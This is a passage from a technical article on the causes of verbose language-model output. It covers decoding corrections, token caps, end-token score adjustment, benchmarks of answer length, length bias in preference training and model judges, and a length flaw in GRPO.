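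|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 24.9 | 3.7 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Division by length | 26.2 | 25.3 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Tuned word reward | 26.5 | 25.7 | 0.98 | 1.02 |

Without a correction, 37.3% of the translations at beam width 1,000 were empty. Either correction prevented nearly all of the loss in quality, which is good evidence that wide beams had failed mainly because their output was too short. Even with a correction, though, the wider search took more computation than the narrow one and didn't produce better translations.

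The best reward depended heavily on the task. At width 10 it was 1.20 for French to English (multiplying each token's probability by 3.3) and 0.35 for English to French (multiplying it by 1.4), although the two systems had the same design and were trained on the same data in opposite directions. On English to French, uncorrected output at width 10 was already slightly too long, and both corrections lowered BLEU a little.

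A large reward can also make output too long. With $\gamma = 0.6$, every token with a probability above 0.55 raises the score, so continuing improves a candidate's score whenever the next words are easy to predict. "Breaking the Beam Search Curse" describes a variant that applies the reward only up to an expected length, calculated from the length of the source. If translations average 1.1 words per source word, the reward for a 20-word sentence stops at 22 words. This calculation doesn't work for open questions, where a short prompt may need a long answer. Length-corrected scores are also riskier for open questions because the tokens in a loop are highly probable, and each further copy can improve the average.

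### A "length penalty" that lengthens

Software libraries usually call this kind of correction a length penalty, although it normally favours longer output. *Generation*, in Hugging Face's documentation for its Transformers library, describes a `length_penalty` setting. The library raises the output's length to the power of this setting and divides the log-probability by the result. Log-probabilities are negative, so dividing by a larger number raises the score towards zero. A value above 0 therefore favours longer output, and only a value below 0 favours shorter output.

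The library uses the plain length, without Google's constants, so penalty values don't carry over from one formula to the other. At 0.6, the short answer in the example above scores −1.21 and the long one scores −0.96, so the long answer ranks first, whereas the short one ranked first under Google's formula with the same value.

The setting applies only to beam-based generation. OpenVINO, another library for running models, also lists it among its beam search settings. Greedy decoding and ordinary sampling produce a single output, so they have no finished candidates to rank by score. Changing the setting therefore has no effect on the length of a sampled chat answer.

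### Minimum lengths and stop strings

A minimum length works under any decoding rule. The program sets the end token's probability to zero until the output reaches the minimum. This can change the content, as an example in Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* shows. A small model continues the prompt "A number:" with "one". With a minimum of 10 tokens, including the prompt, it writes "one thousand, nine hundred and ninety-four". Blocking the end token changed the number because the model had to add words that still made sense after "one".

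OpenAI tells developers that it has no setting for a minimum number of tokens and that they should ask for a minimum length in the prompt instead.

A stop string is a piece of text that ends generation as soon as the model writes it. If a developer wants a single paragraph, a blank line can serve as the stop string, because models usually write one between paragraphs. This works well when the useful text always ends the same way, but it can cut the output short if the string also occurs in the middle, as a blank line does in most computer code.

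### Why a token cap doesn't make text concise

A token cap limits how many tokens the program will generate. Generation stops when the output reaches the cap, even in the middle of a word. The cap does not change the model's probabilities before that point, so under greedy decoding, an answer capped at 200 tokens is identical to the first 200 tokens of the uncapped answer. If the uncapped answer opens by restating the question, the capped one does too, and the reader loses the end of the answer instead.

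Anthropic's documentation describes its cap as an absolute maximum and notes that its models may stop earlier. When a Claude response reaches the cap, the service reports this as the reason for stopping, so the developer's program can tell a truncated answer from a finished one. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* suggests sending another request to continue the text. If the cap interrupts an instruction to an outside tool, the developer has to retry with a higher cap.

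Some software can force the last token before the cap to be an end token, but this only makes the output look finished. In one of Hugging Face's examples, a model counting upwards ends with "7," followed by a forced end token. A test that checked only for an end token would count this output as complete.

Token caps harm reasoning models most, because the chain of thought comes first and uses up the tokens. A developer reported in *Responses API* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, that some models returned no visible answer under a tight cap, even though they had generated tokens.

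Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, measured the loss. They gave Qwen3-8B 1,319 grade-school maths problems with its thinking mode on and off. With a cap of 256 tokens, 98.6% of the responses with thinking were cut off, and accuracy was 18.0%, compared with 87.5% without thinking. Accuracy under a cap follows from

$$\text{accuracy} = F\,a_{\text{finished}} + (1-F)\,a_{\text{cut off}},$$

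where $F$ is the share of responses that finish in time and each $a$ is the accuracy of that group. At a cap of 512 tokens, 37.4% finished and 99.0% of those were correct, while only 31.8% of the others were, which gives 56.9% overall. Without thinking, the figure was 93.1%. The finished responses probably owe part of their high accuracy to easier problems, which take less working.

Larger models did not perform better under the limit. With a 512-token cap and thinking enabled, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model finished only 0.7% of its responses and had an accuracy of 18.4%, compared with 95.5% with thinking disabled. Larger models in this family wrote longer chains of thought, so the same cap cut off more of them.

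Nie and colleagues recovered some of the loss by giving the answer a separate token budget. If the reasoning reaches its cap, the program passes the unfinished text to the same model with thinking turned off and asks for an answer. On MATH-500, a version that first tries to answer without thinking, then allows 4,096 tokens of reasoning on the remaining problems, scored 74.0%, compared with 71.0% for ordinary thinking under a single cap of 4,096 tokens.

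*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a related method, budget forcing, which controls how long a model reasons. To end the reasoning, the program inserts the token that marks the end of thinking, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and the model then gives the best answer it has. To lengthen it, the program blocks that token and can add "Wait".

*ThinkBit* (2026) used the first version on Qwen3-1.7B. When the program forced an answer to MATH-500 problems after about 1,000 tokens of thinking, accuracy was 74.2%. It rose to 82.4% at 4,000 tokens and 90.0% at 16,000, about the same as the 90.2% the model reached with up to 32,000 tokens and no forced answer. A copy compressed to a common 2-bit format did better when stopped early. It scored 41.4% with an answer forced after 1,000 tokens. When left to run, it scored 27.8%, and many of its chains of thought never finished.

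### Raising the end token's score

A gentler alternative to a length cap is to make stopping more likely by raising the end token's score. Adding 0.69 to the score doubles the token's odds. If the token's probability is small and the same at every step, this roughly halves the average length of sampled outputs. Under greedy decoding, the addition changes the output only if it lifts the end token's score above every other token's.

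Raising the end token's score shortens text by ending it sooner, but it can cut the text off mid-sentence. Hugging Face's documentation illustrates this with a setting that raises the score at an increasing rate once the text passes a chosen length. In the example, GPT-2 is writing a sentence about a book on starting a social network. With only a 30-token cap, the text ends with "published in 2010. Although". With a steep rise in the end token's score, it breaks off at "which", before the date. With a very gradual rise, it stops after "published in 2010."

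A fixed adjustment can also cover the whole vocabulary. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) shortened a model's answers without retraining it by learning one number for each token and adding it to that token's score at every step. The learned numbers strongly favoured a small set of tokens that stop the text, mark a boundary or belong to a compact format, and suppressed a broad set used in explaining, deriving and continuing. The main risk is cutting too much, because the numbers stay the same throughout the answer and cannot be adjusted to keep an explanation that the reader needs.

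Decoding can shorten a reasoning model's output by raising the probability of the token that ends the thinking. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes this approach and another that suppresses words such as "wait", which tend to start another round of checking. It also describes a method that predicts how much reasoning is left at each step and combines the prediction with the model's own token probabilities. *Length Value Model* (2026) trains a separate model to estimate the remaining length and uses the estimate to steer decoding. Unlike a fixed adjustment, both predictive methods can respond to the text generated so far.

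### MinimalLM

*Say Less, Mean Better* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test of stop-token adjustment on ordinary answers. Its system, MinimalLM, needs no training. It prompts the model to be brief, raises the end-token score, and checks that the text is at a suitable place to stop.

The researchers first hoped to remove redundant passages. But each token depends on the text before it, so a decoder can't skip a passage and continue as if the passage were there. A signal meant to discourage redundant content changed only 12 of 24,021 greedy decisions. Stopping when the text became redundant often lost useful information that would have come later. The researchers therefore concentrated on when to stop.

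Before the model writes anything, an instruction asks it to address every part of the request within about 200 words, put the most important information first and finish every sentence. During decoding, the program changes the end token's score $z_{\text{end}}$ at step $t$ to

$$z'_{\text{end}} = z_{\text{end}} + 1.1\, b_t\, g_t\, \ell_t\, m_t, \qquad \ell_t = \left(\frac{t - t_{\min}}{t_{\max} - t_{\min}}\right)^{1.5}.$$

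Here $m_t$ is the gap between the end token's score and the highest score of any token. The factor $\ell_t$ is 0 up to the length $t_{\min}$, rises to 1 at $t_{\max}$, and stays there. These two lengths are set for each model so that about a quarter of its usual answers are shorter than $t_{\min}$ and about half are shorter than $t_{\max}$. The factor $g_t$ depends on how spread out the next-token probabilities are.

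When $g_t$ and $b_t$ are both 1, halfway between the two lengths the adjustment closes about 39% of the gap, which is too little to change the output under greedy decoding. At $t_{\max}$ it closes 110% of the gap, so the end token outranks every other token and the answer stops. In practice, the adjustment began to end answers at around 380 tokens.

The factor $b_t$ restricts where the text may stop. It is 1 if the text so far ends in a complete sentence or a closed block, with all brackets and code sections closed, and 0 otherwise. Full stops in abbreviations and list numbers do not count as sentence endings. If an answer reaches the cap of 1,024 tokens in mid-sentence, the program trims it to the last complete sentence. Only 5 of 990 answers needed this.

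The researchers tested the parts separately on 330 questions from three public benchmarks, using greedy decoding and three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They detected cut-off answers with a fixed rule, which matched a human reader's judgement on all 96 answers checked. Another language model, Phi-4, scored each answer out of 10 and judged whether it was incomplete, meaning either cut off or missing something the user had asked for.

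| System | Quality | Tokens saved | Judged incomplete | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 8.42 | – | 14.7% | 5.7% |
| Instruction only | 8.07 | 45.3% | 22.0% | 0.6% |
| Raised end-token score only | 7.51 | 32.6% | 55.2% | 59.3% |
| MinimalLM without the check | 7.83 | 50.8% | 31.6% | 17.3% |
| MinimalLM without the instruction | 8.22 | 19.8% | 21.7% | 0.3% |
| MinimalLM | 8.04 | 47.6% | 23.4% | 0.0% |

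Nearly all of the saving came from the instruction, which cut tokens by 45.3% by itself. Adding the changes to decoding raised that to 47.6%, with almost the same quality. These changes mattered more for Mistral-7B, the model that responded least to the instruction, where the saving rose from 17.5% to 23.1%. For Qwen2.5-3B, it was about 68% with or without them.

Raising the end token's score without safeguards cut off most answers, because once the adjustment is large enough, the end token has the highest score even mid-sentence. In one test, Mistral-7B was asked for five examples of how politicians use a fallacy, and it needed 618 tokens without any control. With only the raised score, it stopped after 390 tokens, in the middle of the third example. With the full system, it gave all five in 421 tokens.

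A common automatic check missed this fault. It measured how similar the cut-off answers were to the originals, and they passed because the beginning of a text resembles the whole.

Alyosify and colleagues also truncated the uncontrolled answers to match MinimalLM's token savings. These answers scored 6.46, or 6.82 after trimming to a complete sentence, compared with MinimalLM's 8.04. However, they preserved more of the original content, 58% against 37%. A truncated answer keeps every detail up to the cut, whereas one planned to be short leaves out details throughout.

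MinimalLM may leave out content that users asked for. Phi-4 marked 22.9% of MinimalLM's answers as missing requested parts, compared with 12.6% of answers generated without any control. This is weak evidence, because Phi-4's judgements of missing parts matched those of human readers only slightly more often than chance, and it marked too many parts as missing. Human readers judged none of a sample of 24 MinimalLM answers incomplete, but a sample that small could easily miss a modest increase. The trial also covered only small models under greedy decoding, so the savings may differ in size for large assistants that use sampling.

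A fixed target can also lengthen answers that were already short. In another test of Mistral-7B, with one question from each of eight subjects, MinimalLM shortened seven answers by 23% to 62% but lengthened the mathematics answer from 183 tokens to 260. One question can't establish a pattern for mathematics, but the cause is fairly clear. Raising the end token's score can only make an answer stop sooner, so the extra length must have come from the instruction and its target of about 200 words.

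## Why chat assistants are wordy under ordinary sampling

Most chat assistants sample their answers instead of searching for the most probable text. But sampling is also a decoding rule, and it might itself lengthen answers. The most direct way to test this is to change only the decoding rule and compare the lengths of the answers.

### Changing only the temperature

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*. Four open models answered 120 problems from recent mathematics contests, eight times each, at a temperature of 0.6 or 0.7 and again at 1.0. The researchers repeated the test after 100 steps of on-policy self-distillation, in which a model learns to match a frozen copy of itself that can also see the solution. The table gives the average number of tokens per response.

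| Model | Temperature | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.6 | 18,600 | 22,400 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.0 | 18,000 | 21,400 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.7 | 9,200 | 10,600 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.0 | 9,200 | 10,700 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.6 | 22,800 | 43,400 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.0 | 23,100 | 43,700 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.6 | 7,600 | 7,400 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.0 | 7,600 | 7,200 |

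Raising the temperature never changed the average length by more than 5%. Training Qwen3-4B-Thinking for 100 steps nearly doubled it at both temperatures, while accuracy fell by more than nine percentage points.

Fine-tuning on worked solutions had an even larger effect. On the same contests, the pretrained Qwen3-4B averaged 3,000 tokens per response before this fine-tuning and 14,300 after it. Its accuracy rose from 7% to 35%, so a good part of the extra length was probably useful.

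Contest solutions are mostly reasoning, so temperature might affect everyday chat answers differently. But the range from 0.6 to 1.0 covers the settings Qwen recommends for its models.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance Is Not Speed*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, at higher temperatures. On grade-school maths problems, responses at a temperature of 1.2 were 1.27 times as long as at 1.0, with almost the same accuracy. At 1.5 they were 3.94 times as long, 48% of them reached the 2,048-token limit, and accuracy fell from 97% to 31%. On programming problems at 1.5, responses were 1.82 times as long and only 8% were correct.

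Qwen3-8B's responses were only 2% to 4% longer at the higher temperatures. However, a quarter of its answers to the grade-school problems already reached the length limit at a temperature of 1.0, so the limit may have hidden some of the increase.

The GPT-OSS result is the best evidence that decoding can make a post-trained model long-winded, but it suggests that likelihood-maximising decoding is not the cause. Raising the temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely to be chosen, made the text longer.

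Wang and colleagues' main experiment supports the same conclusion. It concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small model draft several tokens and the large model check them all at once. In its strict form, the output has exactly the same distribution as the large model's own samples, so the average length stays the same. Looser forms save time by accepting more of the draft. Across 360 combinations of models, tasks and acceptance rules, the loosest settings made outputs 1.54 times as long on average, although the median increase was only 8%.

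The researchers traced which GPT-OSS tokens the looser rules had let through. Under four of the five rules, the large model assigned these tokens a median probability between 1% and 9%. Nearly all the extra text went into the model's thinking, and little of it was exact repetition. On grade-school problems that the model solved either way, half of the extra tokens came after the correct answer had appeared. Wang and colleagues do not know why an unlikely token leads to more thinking. The model may treat it as a mistake that needs checking, but they did not test this.

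Few users will encounter these conditions. Current assistants usually run at a temperature of about 1, where neither model had the problem on a comparable scale.

### Why the decoding rule matters less after post-training

In *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared 14 decoding methods on the base and chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They measured the quality of the output, not its length. The base model solved between 7.8% and 21.2% of a set of short programming tasks, depending on the method. The chat model solved between 16.0% and 21.6%, so the choice of method mattered much less for the chat model.

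One reason is that the chat model's next-token probabilities were far more concentrated than the base model's. When the models wrote news articles, the average entropy of these probabilities was 0.52 for the chat model and 2.37 for the base model. If one token has most of the probability at nearly every step, sampling and greedy decoding will often produce much the same text, and any padding in that text must already be in the model's probabilities.

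The chat model also repeated itself much less under greedy decoding. But it often failed to end its outputs properly with DoLa, an unusual decoding method that chooses tokens by comparing the predictions of different layers of the network.

### Measuring the excess

To measure how much assistants overwrite, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, collected 304 prompts that need only a short reply in a benchmark called YapBench and wrote the shortest adequate answer to each. There are three kinds:

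- 60 prompts are empty or unclear, such as "help" or a row of dots, and need only a brief request for clarification or an acknowledgement.
- 126 prompts ask for a single fact. For "Who wrote 1984?" the minimal answer is "George Orwell".
- 118 prompts ask for one line of code or one command.

If $L_i$ is the length of a model's answer to prompt $i$ in characters and $B_i$ the length of the minimal answer, the excess is

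$$\max(0,\; L_i - B_i).$$

The researchers took the median excess for each kind of prompt and averaged the three medians. They left out formatting characters and any reasoning that the service reports separately from the answer. The table shows some of the ten lowest-scoring models out of the 76.

| Model | Overall | Unclear prompts | Facts | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
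| kimi-k2-0905 | 44.7 | 81 | 38.5 | 14.5 |
| gpt-4 | 51.2 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 |
| glm-4.7 | 66.3 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 |
| grok-4-fast | 70.2 | 55.5 | 153.5 | 1.5 |
| gpt-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| gpt-5.2 with reasoning | 89.8 | 196.5 | 45.5 | 27.5 |

The winner, gpt-3.5-turbo, is a model from 2023. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, it named Jupiter. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 also gave the planet's diameter and compared its size with that of other planets.

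The models differ in where they add text. Grok-4-fast wrote almost nothing beyond the requested line of code, but added over 150 characters to a typical factual answer. GPT-5.2 was fairly brief on factual questions but much less so on unclear prompts. Turning on its reasoning hardly changed the length of its visible answers, so longer reasoning does not necessarily produce a longer reply.

Borisov and colleagues set the temperature to 0 wherever the service allowed it, so YapBench mostly measures greedy decoding and cannot show what ordinary sampling adds. But because the decoding rule was roughly constant and excess length still varied about tenfold between models, those differences must come mainly from the models.

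Newer models scored slightly worse on YapBench on average. Among the 57 models with a known release date, the correlation between date and excess length was 0.21, so date accounts for about 4% of the variation. A correlation that large would arise by chance more than one time in ten. YapBench is therefore poor evidence that assistants in general are getting wordier, but it shows that a more capable model is not necessarily more concise.

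The benchmark has other limits. It does not check whether answers are correct, so a short wrong answer would get a perfect score. The rationale is that nearly any assistant can answer these questions. The minimal answer is partly a matter of judgement, especially for unclear prompts, where some users would welcome a few suggestions. All the prompts are single messages in English, sent without the system instructions that a chat product normally adds. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Because every prompt calls for a very short answer, the results are weak evidence of how much padding there is in an essay or a piece of medical advice.

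### What preference training rewarded in 2023

If the wordiness is in the model's probabilities, some stage of training put it there. The classic evidence concerns preference training. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained fine-tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains people's comparisons of answers to open questions. Stack ranks answers on technical forums by users' votes. RLCD contains pairs of replies written by a model, with one reply in each pair written after an instruction to be less helpful.

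For each set, the researchers fitted a reward model $R$ in the standard way, so that the probability of preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

$$\frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)}+e^{R(x,y_2)}}.$$

The language model was then trained to score highly, with the usual penalty for moving away from its starting point. Average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens for WebGPT answers, from 203 to 257 for Stack answers, and from 59 to 94 for RLCD replies.

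To check whether the longer answers were simply better, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers from before and after training by length, in 20-token ranges, and measured how much the reward rose within each group. A change in length cannot explain this part of the improvement. It made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT (0.02 out of 0.82), 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

The 2% figure is less precise than it looks, because the trained model's answers were so much longer that few groups contained answers from both versions. The researchers repeated the comparison with a stronger penalty, which kept the average answer length at 120 tokens. In that comparison, 15% of the gain was unrelated to length, which is still a small share.

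They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|,$$

where $L$ is a target, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT. The score is highest at the target and falls on either side. The table shows how often simulated judges, built from OpenAI's models, preferred the answers to those of the starting model, with the average length in brackets.

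| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Training with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight samples, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A reward formula based only on length did about as well as a reward model fitted to thousands of comparisons. But length alone did not explain the judges' preferences. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and won slightly less than half the time, while answers from the model trained on the length formula averaged only 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Training for length must have changed the content too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model kept the model from simply padding its answers, so it had to become more descriptive to write more. Without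 the penalty, answers averaged 167 tokens and won only 53% of comparisons.

### From a slight preference to a much longer answer

The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons, 59.6% of those in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. Yet the reward models' scores correlated closely with length, at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively.

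Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the reward models learned. For most pairs of answers, the models barely distinguished the better one from the worse, even after several passes through the data. When they did separate a pair confidently, they usually scored the longer answer higher, both when it was better and when it was worse.

Reinforcement learning can then turn a small bonus for length into a large effect. As in the analysis of typicality bias, the best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{R(y)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the reward is the true quality $g(y)$ plus a bonus of $c$ for every token,

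$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto P_0(y \mid x)\, e^{g(y)/\beta}\, \big(e^{c/\beta}\big)^{|y|}.$$

Suppose that all answers are equally good, that the end token starts with a probability of 0.01 at every step, and that $c/\beta$ is 0.005. Each extra token then multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 1.005. This roughly halves the end token's probability, so plain sampling, without any search, gives answers about twice as long. Translation researchers used the same multiplication when they added a word reward to beam search, but here it becomes part of the model.

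### Attempted remedies

Singhal and colleagues tried seven changes to the training. Four concerned the reinforcement learning:

- a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model;
- leaving long outputs out of the training;
- subtracting a length penalty from the reward;
- rescaling the reward so that it varied less from batch to batch.

The other three changed the reward model's data. Balancing meant removing pairs until longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often at each difference in length. Random pairing added examples in which an answer to the question asked was preferred to an answer to a different question. Filtering kept only pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence.

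The table shows the answers' average length in tokens and, in brackets, how often the simulated judges preferred them to answers from ordinary preference training. A dash means there is no result, usually because training failed to raise the reward.

| Training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 100 (42%) | 203 (42%) | 59 (37%) |
| Ordinary preference training | 230 (50%) | 257 (50%) | 94 (50%) |
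| Stronger penalty | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
| Long outputs left out | 127 (48%) | – | – |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72 (44%) |
| Rescaled reward | 128 (49%) | 249 (46%) | 82 (41%) |
| Balanced data | – | 148 (57%) | 82 (44%) |
| Random pairing | 139 (49%) | 256 (58%) | 112 (44%) |
| Filtered data | 141 (44%) | 244 (44%) | 97 (50%) |

On WebGPT, rescaling the reward removed most of the extra length with almost no loss in preference. Balancing the Stack data worked best, producing answers that were shorter than the starting model's and won 57% of comparisons. No remedy worked on all three sets. A reward model trained on balanced WebGPT data was right only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance, and on RLCD the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

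These models were small and trained in 2023, and developers have since tried more direct ways to control length in training. Still, a reward model can learn a strong preference for length from data that only weakly favours it. It is harder to say how far this explains the wordiness of today's assistants, because their developers rarely publish the preference data or reward models they use.

### Length bias in model judges

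Developers also use language models as judges to rank assistants and to supply training rewards, so a judge's bias can carry over into the next model. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge should have called each pair a tie. The length score is the share of pairs where the judge chose the longer answer minus the share where it chose the shorter. The second score compares answers formatted in Markdown, which provides headings and bullet points, with plain prose of the same content.

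| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Evidently, not every model judge has a length bias. Three of the five favoured longer answers, one was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards shorter ones. Its score of −0.12 over 50 pairs means that the shorter answer won only six more times than the longer one, so its preference could be chance.

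The judges were also right to prefer longer answers when the extra length added content. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a cut-off copy of the longer one, and every judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

Formatting affected four of the five judges more than length did, all except Llama. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Rewarding headings and bullet points could encourage answers that turn one fact into a short briefing, although Soumik did not train a model on these judgements to test this.

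Chiang and Lee (2024) found a more serious version of the bias when GPT-4 was the judge. As Borisov and colleagues describe the experiment, the questions looked like grade-school maths problems, but the answer was already in the prompt. Chat models often did long calculations anyway, which sometimes introduced errors. The judge tended to prefer the long answer even when it was wrong and the short one was right.

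People who rank assistants can correct for length afterwards. Dubois and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model of the judge's preferences that included length as a factor, then removed that factor to estimate how often an assistant would win if answers were equally long. The corrected rankings agreed better with those from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers.

### A length flaw in GRPO

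Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers needs no judge of style, yet a common version of it can favour length for purely arithmetical reasons. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes $G$ responses to the same question. Each response $y_g$ gets a reward $r_g$, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Leaving out the terms that keep each update small, training maximises

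$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_g|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y_g|}\rho_{g,i}\,\hat{A}_g, \qquad \hat{A}_g = \frac{r_g - \bar r}{s_r}.$$

Here $\bar r$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\rho_{g,i}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. A positive $\hat{A}_g$ makes the response's tokens more probable, and a negative one makes them less so. The flaw is the factor $1/|y_g|$, which spreads a fixed total over all the tokens of a response.

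Suppose two of four responses are right and two are wrong. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each wrong response has $\hat{A} = -1$. One wrong response has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000.

| Wrong response | Weight per token, divided by its own length | Weight per token, divided by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | −0.010 | −0.001 |
| 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −0.001 |

Under GRPO's formula, if one wrong response is ten times as long as another, training pushes down each of its tokens only a tenth as hard. Among right answers, shorter ones get a larger boost per token. The flaw should therefore lengthen wrong answers in particular.

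Dividing every response by the same number, as in the last column, fixes this. Every token in a wrong response then gets the same penalty, whatever the response's length, and the long response receives ten times the total penalty of the short one. Li and colleagues credit Liu and colleagues (2025) with identifying a length bias in GRPO. They also list a later variant, DAPO, which computes its loss at the token level and adjusts the reward for overlong responses.

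GRPO does not always make responses longer in practice. Li and colleagues trained fine-tuned Qwen3 models with it for 100 steps. The average response fell from 14,300 tokens to 14,200 on maths problems for the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 9,700 to 7,500 on coding tasks for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. These runs were short, and the researchers capped responses during training at 20,480 or 24,576 tokens. A response that reached the cap before giving its answer would normally have earned no reward, which may have discouraged length.

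The flaw also mainly affects reasoning, which many assistants hide or show separately. It could explain why a chain of thought runs on, but it doesn't as easily explain why a model adds three facts about Jupiter to its answer.

### Writing more when unsure

Another explanation is that models write more when they are uncertain, which Zhang and colleagues (2025) call verbosity compensation. According to the summary by Borisov and colleagues, the study found that models often used more words than necessary even when told to be concise, and that GPT-4 did so about half the time on some tasks. The wordy answers were often less accurate than the concise ones, and tended to have higher perplexity and other signs of uncertainty.

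Training might teach models to write longer answers when they are uncertain. A model that is uncertain between two answers can give both, along with a caveat and some background, and a rater may well give it partial credit. But the evidence is a correlation between uncertainty and length, and difficult questions could cause each separately, since they often need longer answers.

Uncertainty also doesn't explain much of the verbosity that YapBench measures. The models that wrote a paragraph about Jupiter had no trouble answering the question, and their extra facts were correct. Uncertainty is a more plausible explanation for long replies to unclear prompts, which don't specify what the user wants. But the sensible response to that uncertainty would be a short question, and Borisov and colleagues attribute the long replies to a habit of offering help whether or not the prompt calls for any.

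### Do longer answers say more?

People who prefer longer answers may have a good reason. Hu and colleagues (2024) divided the quality of an answer into desirability, which does not depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which they measured by conditional entropy. They concluded that longer answers win comparisons mainly because they contain more information.

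All five of Soumik's judges recognised when a longer answer was more complete, and more than half of the reward gain on Stack did not come from length. Training that penalised all length would therefore lose something of value. But three of the judges preferred the longer answer even when it only expanded the shorter one, so added information cannot explain the whole preference for length.

More information is also not always what the reader needs, and entropy measures only how unpredictable the content is. If someone asks which planet is the largest, an answer that adds Jupiter's diameter contains more information, and a comparison that counts facts will favour it. Borisov and colleagues cite a study by Juneja and colleagues (2024) in which people often preferred short answers for simple tasks. The same extra paragraph can be useful in reply to an open question and padding in reply to a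 closed one, so a training signal that rewards it equally in both cases will teach a model to add detail even when a one-word answer is enough.

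## Instruction tuning, length-aware training and requests for brevity

Much of a chat assistant's wordiness comes from its training, so developers can also reduce it there. They can choose shorter example answers, correct for length in preference training, or train the model to follow requests for short answers.

### Learning when an answer is finished

Pretraining does little to teach a base model to stop after answering a question. On a web page, a comment, a second answer or another question often follows an answer, so the end token has a low probability at the point where a chat reply should end. In instruction tuning, every example answer finishes with an end token, so the model learns to stop once an answer is complete. It also learns not to stop before writing anything, which helps explain why the tuned versions of LLaMA-7B had fewer empty modes.

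The model copies the length of its examples too. Suppose it can't tell whether an answer is complete and has to give the end token the same probability $h$ at every position. If $N$ example answers contain $T$ tokens in total, counting the end tokens, the training loss is

$$-N\log h \;-\; (T-N)\log(1-h).$$

This is smallest at $h = N/T$, which is one divided by the average length. If the examples average 50 tokens, $h = 0.02$ and plain sampling produces answers that also average 50 tokens. A real model also uses the content, so it can learn to answer a factual question in one line and an open one in ten, but only if its examples do the same. If every example adds three background facts, the end token will have a low probability until the model has written three.

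*Reliability Under Randomness* (Grover, 2025) tested whether models stop when told to. It gave three models 240 arithmetic questions and instructed them to output only the final number. Each model answered every question once under greedy decoding and four times at each of three temperatures. The table gives the share of outputs that contained only a number.

| Model | Training | Greedy decoding | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 |
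|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-7B | Base | 0% | 0% | about 1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Instruction-tuned | 58.8% | 58.9% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Instruction-tuned | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The decoding rule made almost no difference. Grover plausibly credits instruction tuning for the tuned models' steadiness, but the models differ in much more than tuning. Mixtral uses about 13 billion parameters for each token, Qwen about 3 billion and OLMoE about 1.3 billion. OLMoE and Mixtral also ran at reduced precision, and Grover did not test any model both before and after tuning. The gap between Mixtral and Qwen does show that instruction tuning doesn't guarantee compliance. A compliant answer can also be wrong, and only about 12% of Qwen's numbers were correct.

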